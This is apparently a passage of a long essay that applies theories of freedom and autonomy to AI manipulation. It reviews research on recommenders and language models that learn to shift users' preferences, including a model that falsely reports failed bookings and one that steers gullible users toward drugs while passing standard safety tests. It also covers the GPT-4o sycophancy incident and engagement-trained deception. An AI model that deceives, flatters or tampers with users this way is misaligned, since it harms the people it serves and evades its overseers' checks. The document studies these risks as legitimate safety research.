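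The narrow view separates two complaints that need different remedies. If only one insurer serves an area, homeowners there lack options even if that insurer is honest, and they need more insurers. A homeowner who can choose from fifty policies but has a bribed adviser needs a better adviser, because ten more policies wouldn't help and might make the homeowner rely on the adviser even more.

Manipulation is still a serious matter. Gingerich (2015) quotes Hausman and Welch's claim that attempts to undermine people's control over their own deliberation are, on the face of it, "as threatening to liberty, broadly understood, as is overt coercion". If "liberty" can be understood that broadly, the narrow and wide views are closer than they first appear.

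In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz treats having options as part of autonomy. His guiding idea is that "people should make their own lives", which requires an adequate range of options, the mental abilities to form and carry out plans, and independence from coercion and manipulation. Raz imagines a man trapped in a pit with enough food to survive. The man has many options, such as when to eat, when to sleep and whether to scratch his left ear, but none of them matters much.

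Under Raz's conditions, taking C off the market would harm the homeowner but would hardly leave them without an adequate range of options in life. The lie about A violates the homeowner's independence, even though the purchase is small. A user who stopped comparing policies altogether might in time lose some of the ability to compare them.

### Counting the options

Economists have tried to measure freedom of choice by comparing sets of options. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, showed that three plausible axioms lead to a very simple rule. Write S ≽ T when the set S offers at least as much freedom as the set T, S ≻ T when it offers more, and S ∼ T when the two offer the same amount. These comparisons must be consistent, so that if S ≽ T and T ≽ U, then S ≽ U. The axioms are:

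1. *Indifference between no-choice situations.* A person with only one option has the same freedom whatever that option is: {x} ∼ {y}.
2. *Strict monotonicity.* Two different options offer more freedom than one of them alone: {x, y} ≻ {x}.
3. *Independence.* Adding the same new option to two sets doesn't change how they compare. If x is in neither S nor T, then S ≽ T exactly when S ∪ {x} ≽ T ∪ {x}.

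Only one ranking of finite, non-empty sets satisfies all three. It ranks S at least as high as T (S ≽ T) exactly when S has at least as many options as T (|S| ≥ |T|).

For the three policies, indifference between no-choice situations gives {B} ∼ {C}, and adding A to both sets gives {A, B} ∼ {A, C}. A homeowner who can choose only between A and B is therefore as free as one who can choose only between A and C, although B covers very little and C covers floods. Strict monotonicity gives {B, C} ≻ {B}, and adding A gives {A, B, C} ≻ {A, B}. Losing C therefore reduces the homeowner's freedom, but no more than losing B would.

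If a purchasing agent refuses to buy policy C and the user has no other way to get it, the number of policies the user can buy falls from three to two. If the assistant instead falsely writes that C excludes floods, or frightens the user with an invented story that C's insurer is about to collapse, the user can still buy any of the three. The number would also be three after an honest conversation, so the counting rule cannot distinguish good advice from a lie or groundless fear.

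Counting options also requires deciding which ones to include. If the assistant leaves C out of its answer, C is still on sale, but the user may never have heard of it. Pettit (2013), in *Freedom as non-domination*, the first chapter of *On the People's Terms*, holds that an option is available only if the person can take it and recognises that they can. By this standard, the omission reduces the user's options to two, as would a lie that C isn't sold in their area.

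A lie about what C covers is harder to classify. Pettit requires people to understand each option "under its relevant aspect", and for a house by a river, the relevant aspect of C is surely that it covers floods. One could say that the user still has the option of buying C but has lost the option of knowingly buying flood cover. Whether the user has three options or two depends on how one describes them, and the counting rule does not specify how to describe them.

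Pattanaik and Xu called the counting principle "naive". One problem is that it counts near-duplicates as separate options. Imagine a policy C′ that is identical to C except for the colour of the membership card. Since {B} ∼ {C}, independence requires {B, C′} ∼ {C, C′}, even though B and C′ are different policies and C and C′ are practically the same. Pattanaik and Xu proposed a measure in 2000 that takes similarity into account. Lahiri (2001), in *On Diversity and Freedom of Choice*, showed that it is the only measure that satisfies three conditions. These conditions keep the indifference between no-choice situations and adjust the other requirements for similarity. Other economists compare how widely the options range, or use people's preferences to decide which options matter.

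These measures of variety better describe how removing options limits freedom. By these measures, ten almost identical policies don't offer much choice, and losing C can reduce a riverside homeowner's freedom more than losing B. But a lie changes neither the number of policies nor their variety, so the measures don't detect it.

Measures based on preferences may even become less accurate when someone manipulates the user. Once the assistant has frightened the user away from C, the user no longer wants it, so removing it appears to be only a small loss. One could avoid this by using the preferences the user would have had if they were calm and well informed. That seems sensible, but it requires examining how the user's preferences were formed, which a measure of the option set alone cannot do.

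### When someone misrepresents an option

Pettit (2024) takes the wide view in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* and distinguishes three ways to hinder someone's choice. The first is to remove an option. The second is to attach a penalty to it, which in Pettit's terms replaces the option X with a different and worse option, X-minus. The third is to mislead the person about whether the option is available or what it is like, which includes lying and manipulating how the person perceives or understands it.

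An operator that sells A in one click but makes customers wait forty minutes on the phone to buy C has replaced the option of buying C with the option of buying C after forty minutes on hold. A discount on A is different because the customer can refuse it. In Pettit's account, such an offer leaves the original option in place and adds another.

The case for treating misrepresentation in the same way rests partly on intuition. Pettit thinks that misleading someone about their options plainly reduces their freedom in that choice, and that a theory that ignored this would make freedom a less important ideal. Marianna Capasso reports in Jongepier and Klenk's collection that *On the People's Terms* describes the result as "forming your will in the dark".

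The philosopher Isaiah Berlin compared options to doors. Someone trying to leave a building is stuck if the exit is locked, but they may be just as stuck if somebody has put a sign on it that reads "Broom cupboard". Misrepresentation of an option is usually easier to escape than its removal, provided that people suspect they are being misled. A person who distrusts the sign can try the handle, and a user who distrusts the assistant can read the policy document.

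*Invisible Influence* (Susser, 2019) describes a change to Uber's app for drivers. The app used to show coloured maps of demand together with the exact premium drivers would earn in each area. In October 2015, Uber kept the colours but removed the figures. This was not an outright lie, and drivers could still go wherever they liked. But they had learned to rely on the colours when the figures were there to confirm them, and now they might cross the city for a premium that the app no longer specified.

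On the wide view, hindering an option can reduce a person's freedom even if they would not have chosen that option. Thomas Hobbes held that people are unfree only when something stops them from doing what they want to do. Berlin objected that a prisoner could then become free by learning to enjoy prison. Pettit calls this objection devastating and concludes that hindering any of a person's options reduces their freedom. So a lie about C interferes with the user's choice even if they would have bought A anyway. Evidence that the lie changed the decision would show how much damage it did, but isn't needed to show that the assistant interfered.

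Hillel Steiner, Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer maintain that only prevention makes people less free. Defenders of that position can still find a loss of freedom in many lies and threats by looking at combinations of actions. A user who is lied to about C can still buy it, but can't buy it without being misled about it, so their overall freedom is slightly smaller. But this misdescribes the complaint. The homeowner wanted flood cover and would care little about losing the chance to buy C without being lied to.

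The wide view is harder to defend when manipulation works through mood. In Mark Twain's novel, Tom Sawyer gets his friends to whitewash a fence for him by pretending to love the job. The philosopher Patricia Greenspan points out that they didn't have to do it and that nobody misled them about what the work involved. They picked up Tom's feigned enthusiasm and came to value the task. She doubts that such manipulation always interferes with freedom more than ordinary dealings between people do, or that a loss of freedom is essentially what makes it wrong.

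A defender of Pettit could reply that Tom misrepresented how enjoyable the work was. But if feigned enthusiasm is enough to reduce freedom, every salesperson who feigns it makes customers slightly less free. Greenspan's doubt seems justified in such cases. If an AI assistant praises A enthusiastically without misdescribing anything, it is more natural to ask how this affects the user's judgement than which option it has closed.

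### When a preference is the user's own

The homeowner wanted flood cover from the start, but a system can also change what its user wants. Imagine a man who has always worn a cheap watch. After a year of videos that a recommender system chose for him, he wants one that costs $9,000. He knows the price and what the watch can do, he can easily decline to buy it, and he has as many options as before, but it is not obvious whether the desire is really his.

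Harry Frankfurt proposed in 1971 that people have desires about their own desires. An addict may want a drug and also want not to be moved by that craving. On this view, a desire is a person's own if they want it to be the one they act on. The man passes this test if he is glad to have become a watch lover.

However, the videos may have produced that gladness too, for instance by constantly praising people who appreciate craftsmanship. Asking whether he also endorses being glad doesn't help, because a system that can shape his desires and his attitude to them might shape that attitude too.

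Gerald Dworkin added a requirement of procedural independence, which means that other people must not have subverted the reflection by which a person endorses a desire. This deals with engineered endorsement, but to apply the requirement, one must already know which influences subvert reflection and which improve it. Using autonomy to explain what is wrong with manipulation is therefore circular.

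John Christman looks at how the desire was formed. In his 1991 version, the test is roughly whether the person would have resisted that process if they had paid attention to it and could reflect on it without distortion. In a 2009 book, which Susser and colleagues use, he distinguishes competency, the ability to think through a choice and act on it, from authenticity. Authenticity means that, on critical reflection, people would recognise their values and desires as their own. Susser and colleagues add that the reflection can be hypothetical, since nobody examines every motive they act on.

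They also describe a case in which a person can endorse a desire without accepting how they came to have it. Someone has struggled with a bad habit all their life, and one day it simply disappears. They are delighted, but they may also be confused and suspicious about the cause. If an app turned out to have secretly conditioned them, they could welcome the result and still object to how it came about.

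Christman's approach is the most useful of these for online systems because researchers can partly apply it. A researcher could tell the watch lover that the recommender kept showing him watches because they held his attention, and ask whether he minds. Some people would not mind, while others would feel used. The answer would be informative, but it would depend on how the researcher described the process, and the year of videos might itself have made him less likely to mind. Comparing his answer with what he valued a year earlier would help check for this but would not settle it, because people also change their values for good reasons.

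Berlin's example of the prisoner also applies here. If a system gradually puts someone off an option and then removes it, they may feel no frustration but could still have lost something.

### A system that could steer but does not

Suppose the assistant is honest and recommends C. Its operator could still change its standing instructions at any time, and users probably wouldn't notice. Pettit would say that this power can limit users' freedom even before the operator uses it.

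Pettit belongs to the republican tradition, which goes back to ancient Rome and regards a slave as unfree even under a kindly master. The slave may do as he likes all day, but only because the master allows it. Pettit imagines that Berlin's doors are all open but a doorkeeper can shut any of them at will. Someone who walks through does so only with the doorkeeper's permission. Pettit calls this domination, meaning subjection to someone else's power to interfere, whether or not they use it.

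The degree of domination depends, among other things, on how lasting the power is, what kinds of interference it allows, and how difficult or risky it is to interfere. A friend who gives advice can lie, but lying is likely to end the friendship if it comes out. The operator of an assistant that someone consults every day for years can leave options out, make them tedious to obtain or misdescribe them, and doing so involves little difficulty or risk if nobody is checking.

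Capasso applies this idea to digital nudges and concludes that transparency isn't enough, because users may know exactly how a company steers them and still have no way to object. Their freedom depends on whether they can check and contest the influence, and on whether it would be difficult or costly for the company to abuse its position. Interference is therefore compatible with freedom if the people it affects have control over it.

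*Power to Nudge* discusses a similar objection to government nudging, that citizens cannot properly control it and so come under "alien control". Voters can at least remove a government. Competition between companies also limits what an operator can get away with, because users can leave its assistant. But users who never suspect that the assistant is steering them have no reason to leave.

Domination can't explain every case of manipulation. In Pettit's account, only people and organisations can dominate, so the operator may dominate the user, but the software doesn't. If an assistant learned in training to hide the flood exclusion, and the operator neither knew nor could have changed it, nobody had the control that domination requires. Pettit allows that impersonal arrangements can make it easier for some people to dominate others, but this doesn't identify who is responsible.

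To dominate people, a company must also have real power to control them, not merely believe it does. Cambridge Analytica boasted that it could steer voters through their personalities, but the British regulator found little evidence that it could. How much freedom users lose to an assistant's operator depends on how well the assistant could actually change their decisions, which is an empirical question.

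### Unavoidable influence and helpful recommendations

Manipulation is not excusable just because nobody ever chooses free of influence. Sunstein (2024) argues that some choice architecture is inevitable, but some bumping was also inevitable on Jones's subway train, and that didn't excuse pushing a rival out of the door.

Susser and colleagues add that people don't constantly feel manipulated because they can usually understand what is influencing them and allow for it. Most shoppers know why there are sweets beside the till. A customer cannot easily allow for the influence of a web page that a shop has arranged for them alone.

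Another objection is that good recommendations make people freer. Sunstein's example is a satellite navigation system, which in his view promotes human agency. The same is true of an assistant that reads three hundred insurance policies and explains the three that suit the user's house. The number of policies on the market stays the same, but by Pettit's standard the user becomes freer, because people cannot choose options they don't know they have.

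This objection is correct, and a good account of manipulation would not condemn such help. But the defence works because the driver enters the destination. If a navigation system added a detour past a restaurant that had paid for the traffic, it would be using the driver's trust for someone else's purposes. Sunstein writes that ethical objections to helpful design weaken, at least if we trust those who say they aim to help people find their way.

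Susser gives the example of the fitness app Garmin Connect. When the app detected that a user had walked less than usual, it showed a graph of the decline beside "10 Healthy Work Habits". One of the ten was an advertisement for a $40 sleep programme, presented as health advice. The other suggestions may well have widened the user's choices, but the advertisement used the same data and the same appearance of concern to make a sale.

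The table below compares five ways to lead the homeowner away from policy C. The counts refer to the policies the homeowner can actually buy.

| Kind of influence | Example | Effect on options | Count | Hindrance for Pettit? | Effect on autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | A purchasing agent refuses to buy C, and there is no other way to get it | C is gone | 2 | Yes | The user can still judge A and B well but has less to decide about |
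| Obstruction | Buying C takes forty minutes on the phone | C remains, at a higher cost | 3 | Yes, as a penalty | Small if the user can weigh the cost, larger if the delay is meant to wear them down |
| Misrepresentation | The assistant writes that C excludes floods | C remains, but the user doesn't know it is flood cover | 3 | Yes | The user reasons from a false belief |
| Emotional pressure | The assistant tells the user that choosing C would be ungrateful | All three remain | 3 | Only if it distorts how the user sees C or carries a real penalty | Guilt takes the place of the user's own weighing |
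| Rational persuasion | The assistant explains that A pays claims faster, and discloses the commission and the flood exclusion | All three remain, and the user understands them better | 3 | No | The user keeps control and has more to reason with |

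## How systems learn to manipulate without being told to

The insurance assistant could learn to omit the flood exclusion simply because its operator rewarded completed sales. The same can happen with any objective that depends on how users react, such as clicks, watch time or approval, because one way to get a better reaction is to change the user.

Many recommender systems learn by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning. The system shows the user something, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts so that choices followed by higher rewards become more frequent. If the reward is the number of clicks over a month, a video shown on the first day gets credit for clicks in the fourth week. Some of those clicks may come from a user who liked the video and came back for more, and others from a user whose tastes the video changed. Training strengthens both effects because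 the clicks count equally toward the reward.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) gives two reasons why changing users' tastes can bring more clicks. There is more content for some tastes than for others, and people with strong preferences may engage more than people with mild ones. The paper also describes a recommender that increases watch time by steering people into a very long video series, which they keep watching because they have already put so many hours into it.

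### The clicks example

Suppose a recommender can show two kinds of item, A and B. A user clicks on an A item with probability 0.5, and seeing one doesn't change their preferences. They click on the first B item they see with probability 0.4, but after that they click on B items with probability 0.8, whether or not they clicked on the first.

If training counts only the next click, A is better, with 0.5 expected clicks to B's 0.4. Over five steps, always showing A earns 5 × 0.5 = 2.5 expected clicks, while always showing B earns 0.4 + 4 × 0.8 = 3.6. The reward is the number of clicks in both cases, and only the optimisation horizon, the length of time over which training adds up the reward, is different.

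Even a two-step horizon is enough to favor B, by 1.2 to 1.0. Some systems have no fixed end point and instead multiply the value of a click by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, for every step of delay. Always showing A is then worth 0.5/(1 − γ), and always showing B is worth 0.4 + 0.8γ/(1 − γ). Showing B is worth more whenever γ is greater than 0.25, which includes cases where a click counts for almost four times as much as one a step later.

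The arithmetic would be the same whether Item B were a conspiracy video or an introduction to opera. It shows that training favours changing the user, but not whether the change is bad for them.

### Causal influence diagrams

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) formalises the arrow diagrams that researchers use to find incentives. In these causal influence diagrams, a decision node represents the system's choice, a utility node represents what training maximises, and structure nodes represent everything else that matters, such as the user's opinions. For a recommender, one path runs directly from posts to clicks, and another runs from posts to clicks through the user's opinions.

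An instrumental control incentive is an incentive to influence some variable X as a means of getting more reward. Everitt and colleagues proved that a diagram with a single decision allows such an incentive exactly when a path of arrows leads from the decision D through X to the utility U:

D → X → U

The path shows that the incentive is possible, and the numbers determine whether it exists. Leaving aside what the system observes before it decides, the test is whether, for every optimal policy,

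E[U with X as another decision d would have left it] ≠ E[U].

To test for an incentive to control the user's opinions or tastes, one keeps the system's behaviour the same, gives the user the opinions or tastes that a different decision would have produced, and checks whether the expected reward changes. In the five-step clicks example, the best policy always shows B and earns 3.6. If the recommender still showed B but the user had the tastes that A would have produced, it would earn only 5 × 0.4 = 2.0. Because the reward changes, the recommender has an incentive to control the user's tastes.

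When only one step counts, the system has no such incentive, because the user's later tastes don't affect the clicks being counted. Showing B would still change the user, but only as a side effect.

The user's opinions belong in the diagram even if the system stores only clicks. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) illustrates this with two students who click on the same three articles about student politics. Alice clicks because she is interested in politics, and Bob because his friends are in the photographs. Their records are identical, but Alice is more likely than Bob to click on an article about federal politics. A recommender can therefore gain by influencing interests it does not explicitly record.

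### Why an incentive may have no effect

Carroll and colleagues give several reasons why a trained system may never act on an incentive to manipulate: limited data, insufficient training, models that are too simple, and training that settles on a suboptimal strategy. A recommender that never shows the same user item B twice will not learn that the user is more likely to click it the second time. The system may also have too little influence on the user for manipulation to increase total clicks. If seeing B raised the chance of later clicks on it only to 0.5, showing A for five steps would produce 2.5 expected clicks, compared with 2.4 for B.

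Kasirzadeh and Evans define user tampering, roughly, as manipulating users' opinions or preferences to make later recommendations more successful. Tampering is learnable if the recommender can influence users in this way and would get more reward by doing so. A recommender exploits it if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on preferences. This comparison is easy to make in a simulation but very hard on a real platform.

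### Simulated recommenders

The early evidence came from simulations. Kasirzadeh and Evans trained a recommender to offer simulated users 30 political articles, one at a time, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on a centrist or right-wing one. Research on social media had found that exposure to opposing views can polarise people, so the simulation made users more likely to click on articles from their own side after seeing some from the opposing side.

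The recommender spent roughly the first quarter of the session identifying left-wing users' politics. In the second quarter, it mostly showed them right-wing articles, which they were unlikely to click on. In the second half, it showed them left-wing articles, which they now clicked on more often. It showed right-wing users mostly left-wing articles first, then right-wing ones. It did not use this sequence with centrists, whom it could not polarise.

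A much cruder policy, which recommended at random for a third of the session and then stuck to whichever source had done best, earned similar rewards. The recommender therefore gained little from tampering. But the objective did not penalize it, and repeated training kept producing the same strategy.

The 2022 simulation by Carroll and colleagues compared a recommender trained on long-term engagement with a myopic one, which considered only the user's next choice. The simulated users tended to drift towards tastes that were easier to satisfy. The long-term recommender scored 7.49 for engagement and the myopic one 5.71. When the researchers scored the same recommendations by users' initial preferences, the long-term recommender scored −0.08 and the myopic one 1.99. The long-term recommender's users were engaging heavily with things they would not originally have valued. The myopic recommender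 pushed tastes in the same direction, though less strongly.

In both simulations, the researchers decided in advance how content would change people. Carroll and colleagues also chose conditions under which a system would act on its incentive. The results show that ordinary training can find a manipulative strategy if one exists, but not how often one exists on a real platform. As of 2022, according to Carroll and colleagues, nobody had measured that.

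### Language models trained on users' ratings

A recommender can only choose among existing items, while a language model can write the manipulative message itself. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. In each round, the researchers trained the model on these ratings, then collected new conversations with the updated model.

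In one setting, a user asked the model to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. The user couldn't see the failure and tended to give a bad rating when told about it. The model learned to say the booking had gone through, or to discourage the trip, for example by asking whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather. In another setting, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and the model learned to leave out the drawbacks. It also learned to encourage users who wanted to return to drugs or violence, and to agree with extreme political opinions. These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training. Larger models from another family, Gemma-2, also developed them.

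The booking case shows that manipulation doesn't require a long horizon. The model's message affects the rating by making the user falsely believe they have a ticket, and one message is enough to do that.

Most people would presumably not reward a chatbot for encouraging them to take drugs, so the researchers ran versions of the therapy setting in which only some of the simulated users did. Even when these were just 2% of users, the model learned to encourage them and to give everyone else appropriate advice. It identified them from background descriptions suggesting that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The result also held when the descriptions did not mention gullibility. This strategy earns the highest reward because it gives both groups the replies they rate well.

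Manipulation learned this way is also hard to detect. On standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, the model trained with 2% susceptible users scored about the same as the original model. When the researchers had a model from a similar experiment write out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. That looks like intent to manipulate, but written reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at its answer.

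These experiments used only simulated users, and some of their reactions were unrealistic. For instance, users who took up the harmful activity enjoyed it and then rated the chatbot more highly. Williams and colleagues reply that their conclusion requires only a small minority of real users to reward harmful answers. This reply holds if a model can identify those users from what they write or from stored memories of earlier chats. They also cite a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human ratings led models to mislead real evaluators about factual and coding questions. Those models had no information about individual evaluators, so they could learn only tricks that worked on evaluators in general, whereas a model that has such information can tailor its tricks to the person rating it.

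### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A real product went wrong in a similar way in 2025. On 24 and 25 April, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. On Sunday 27 April, the company changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

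The update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In some cases, the model's memory of earlier conversations also made the problem worse. OpenAI called this an early assessment, and it had changed several things at once, so the ratings may not be the only cause.

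Before the release, OpenAI let a small number of users try the new version, and they seemed to like it. Its automated tests generally looked good too, though none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway, largely because the users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. The user trial relied partly on the same kind of rating used in training. If people rate flattery highly, such a trial will make a flattering model look like an improvement.

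### Training models to win customers, votes and attention

Companies can also reward a model directly for sales or engagement. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to compete for simulated audiences and measured other changes in the models' behavior.

| Aim of training | Gain | Accompanying change |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
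| Elections | 4.9% larger vote share | 22.3% more disinformation, 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation, 16.3% more promotion of harmful behaviour |

These changes occurred even though the researchers had told the models to stay truthful. The percentages are relative increases, so a very large one may start from a low base. Real customers might also punish deception that simulated ones miss. But the gains were modest, and a firm looking only at its sales figures would have no reason to suspect that its advertising had become less honest.

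Developers already optimise real chatbots for engagement. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a model used on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, and reports a strong upward trend in engagement over nine months. Its developers trained a second model to predict which replies people would prefer. When they prepared version 12, this predictor scored the new replies higher in 70.7% of comparisons, yet actual engagement fell. The chatbot had learned to get higher scores without becoming more engaging. The developers now aim to keep the figure below 65%. This is a sensible safeguard against a misleading predictor, but it offers no protection if manipulation really does increase engagement.

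Some evidence links troubling messages to longer conversations. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that after the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation lasted more than twice as long on average. Messages in which a chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient also predicted longer conversations. These are correlations, and people already absorbed in a conversation may be more likely to express romantic interest. But if such messages do prolong conversations, training chatbots to keep conversations going would make them more common.

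### Imitation and instructions

Rewards are only one source of manipulation by AI systems. Language models learn from text that includes sales letters, propaganda and messages from people who manipulate their partners. As Carroll and colleagues note, a model can pick up these techniques just by learning to predict text. An operator can also tell a model to manipulate people.

An insurance assistant might not mention that a policy excludes flood damage because insurance advertisements usually don't, because its standing instructions tell it to favour that policy, or because such omissions led to more sales in training. The user would see the same message in each case, but the remedy would differ. Better training examples would help if the assistant was copying advertisements, and an auditor could find an instruction to favour the policy by reading the standing instructions. If training rewarded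 the omission, deleting that instruction won't help, and neither will assurances that nobody at the company wanted to mislead customers.

Researchers can separate these causes by changing one thing at a time. Williams and colleagues began with a model that behaved well in nearly all their settings, so feedback training must have produced most of the harmful behaviour. But the model's agreement with users' political views was already high before feedback training, which increased it further. It was still unclear in 2024 how much of the sycophancy in language models comes from feedback and how much from the text they first learned from.

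### Filtering and shorter horizons

A developer could try to keep manipulative conversations out of the training data. Williams and colleagues used another language model to remove conversations it classified as harmful. This often reduced the problem, but in the booking setting it mainly changed the method of manipulation. The model stopped lying about bookings and learned to talk users out of them, which the filtering model was less likely to detect. Adding examples of safe behaviour did little in the therapy setting, even when they made up 75% of the training data, but it improved the model's scores on standard safety tests, which could give a developer false confidence.

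Another proposal is to shorten the horizon. In the clicks example, a one-step horizon removes any reason to prefer B. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) give the example of Bob, who hates the first conspiracy video he sees (−100 points) but enjoys each later one (+100). Turning him into a conspiracy theorist increases the total reward only if the horizon is at least three steps. They also prove a more general result for simple cases in which a person can change once and never change back. If the average reward after the change is higher than any available without it, a sufficiently long horizon always favours the change.

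Short horizons also create problems. Clickbait attracts immediate clicks but later erodes some of users' trust in the site, so a recommender optimized for short-term results will promote it, while one with a longer horizon may not. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. OpenAI moved in the same direction after the GPT-4o update, writing in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

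That may well reduce the kind of flattery people tire of, but some manipulation could still leave people satisfied in the long run. In another example from the 2024 paper, Alice asks an assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for junk food. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction might learn that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice would then eat badly but feel content, and she would give the assistant excellent ratings.

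### Penalising the change or leaving it out

Developers could keep the long horizon and penalise the system for changing its users. Carroll and colleagues tested a method for this in 2022. It estimates users' preferences from their past choices and predicts how a new recommender would change those preferences. Training then rewards recommendations that would appeal to the user as they were at the start, as they actually become, and as they would have become if the recommendations had been random.

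With this penalty, the long-term recommender's score by users' original preferences rose from −0.08 to 6.21, while its engagement score fell from 7.49 to 5.28. That is a loss of almost 30%, which the researchers call slight but few companies would accept voluntarily. A weaker penalty would reduce engagement less but might not prevent manipulation. In the clicks example, 1.6 of B's 3.6 clicks come from the change in the user. A penalty that cancelled half of those 1.6 clicks would leave B with 2.8, still ahead of A.

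*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes a way to train systems without rewarding them for changing the user. The designer marks some part of the world, such as a user's political beliefs, as "delicate". Training then calculates the reward as if that part had developed in some default way, whatever the system did. The system's influence on that part therefore cannot affect its reward. Everitt and colleagues had suggested a version of this for recommenders, which would be rewarded for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user as they were originally, instead of the clicks they actually receive.

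Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the idea with a robot whose goal is to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person is standing on the short path beside a river. An ordinary reward-maximising robot pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. A robot trained with their method takes the long way round, because the calculation assumes that the person stays put. If the person falls in by accident, though, the robot will use the short path. Similarly, a recommender could respond to a user's new interest in politics without having an incentive to create it.

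In tests on simulated users, the method slowed the drift in preferences without meaningfully reducing accuracy. It did not stop the drift, because these users became more interested in whatever they saw, and even random recommendations changed them somewhat. Removing the incentive stops a system from changing people to get more reward, but the system can still change them by accident.

### Who the user would otherwise have been

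Like judgements of harm, these methods depend on who the user is compared with, and that choice can reverse the result. The table applies four ways of calculating the reward to the clicks example. The last row compares the user with the person they would have become if the recommender had chosen between A and B at random at every step. That person would probably have seen B early and come to like it, so B earns about 3.2 clicks even though the calculation ignores the recommender's own influence.

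| What training counts | Always A | Always B | Training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks over one step | 0.5 | 0.4 | A |
| Clicks over five steps | 2.5 | 3.6 | B |
| Five steps, with the user's tastes as they were at the start | 2.5 | 2.0 | A |
| Five steps, with the tastes that random recommendations would have produced | 2.5 | 3.2 | B |

Using only a user's initial tastes ignores every later change, even though it seems safer. Kasirzadeh and Evans give the example of a user who independently becomes interested in politics while the recommender keeps offering the old topics. The problem is worse for a therapy chatbot. If a client valued an unhealthy way of thinking in the first session, a chatbot that serves those initial preferences may keep encouraging it when the client would otherwise have begun to question it.

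Carroll and colleagues (2024) compare eight objectives and find serious faults in all of them. Judging the system by what the user wants at the end leaves it free to change what they want. Forbidding any departure from the user's natural development also forbids improvements, including the changes people seek from tutors and therapists. The most cautious objective allows a system to influence someone only if every version of the person, before and after, would find the result at least as good as if the system had done nothing. This rule would prevent the recommender from ever showing Bob a conspiracy video, but it can also block useful help when a person's earlier and later selves disagree. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people usually manage to help friends whose wishes change, even without a theory of which wishes should count.

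## Changing what users believe through conversation and suggestion

The users in most of those training experiments were simulated. Researchers have also had language models talk with tens of thousands of real people and measured the people's beliefs before and after. On political questions, a chat of about ten minutes typically moves opinions by several points on a 100-point scale, and some of that change remains a month later.

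### How far a conversation moves beliefs

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments (*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, 2025). They recruited 76,977 adults in the UK and tested 19 language models on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after talking with a model for nine minutes on average. The researchers instructed the model to persuade participants of a particular position. A control group had no such conversation.

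Across conditions, the conversation moved opinions by an average of 9.4 points. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved them by 11.8 points and the August 2024 version by only 8.6, although the two were about the same size and differed only in the training OpenAI gave them after the initial stage. The researchers also trained a model to predict which replies would change people's minds, and used it to pick the best of at least 12 candidate replies at every turn. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, making it about as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. An organisation therefore doesn't need a leading laboratory's resources to build a persuasive chatbot.

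Conversation also persuaded people more than a written message did. Talking with GPT-4o changed people's views 41% more than reading a 200-word message it had written on the issue, and for the larger GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%. A month after a conversation with GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the effect remained.

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested the same thing during election campaigns in the United States, Canada and Poland. Each participant talked with a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates. In the United States, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved people who leaned towards Donald Trump by about 4 points on a 100-point scale, and a model arguing for Trump moved Harris supporters by about 1.5. In Canada and Poland, the effect on opposing voters was around 10 points. The American figures may be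 lower because voters had already heard a lot about both candidates, but they still exceed what political advertisements usually achieve. Roughly a third of the effect persisted for more than a month.

Political opinions can't be marked right or wrong, so these results don't show whether participants ended up better or worse informed. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) used quiz questions instead. Participants earned money for correct answers to ten questions, each with two possible answers. Most had a chat partner, either another person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, who argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. The human partners earned a bonus for persuading participants, which makes the comparison fairer than if they had no reason to try.

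People who took the quiz alone got 70% of the answers right. With a partner arguing for the right answer, they scored 78% if the partner was human and 82% if it was Claude. With a partner arguing for a wrong answer, they scored 62% if the partner was human and 55% if it was Claude. When Claude argued for a wrong answer, participants gave that answer 46% of the time. Claude's influence was smaller than that, because people working alone got 30% of the questions wrong.

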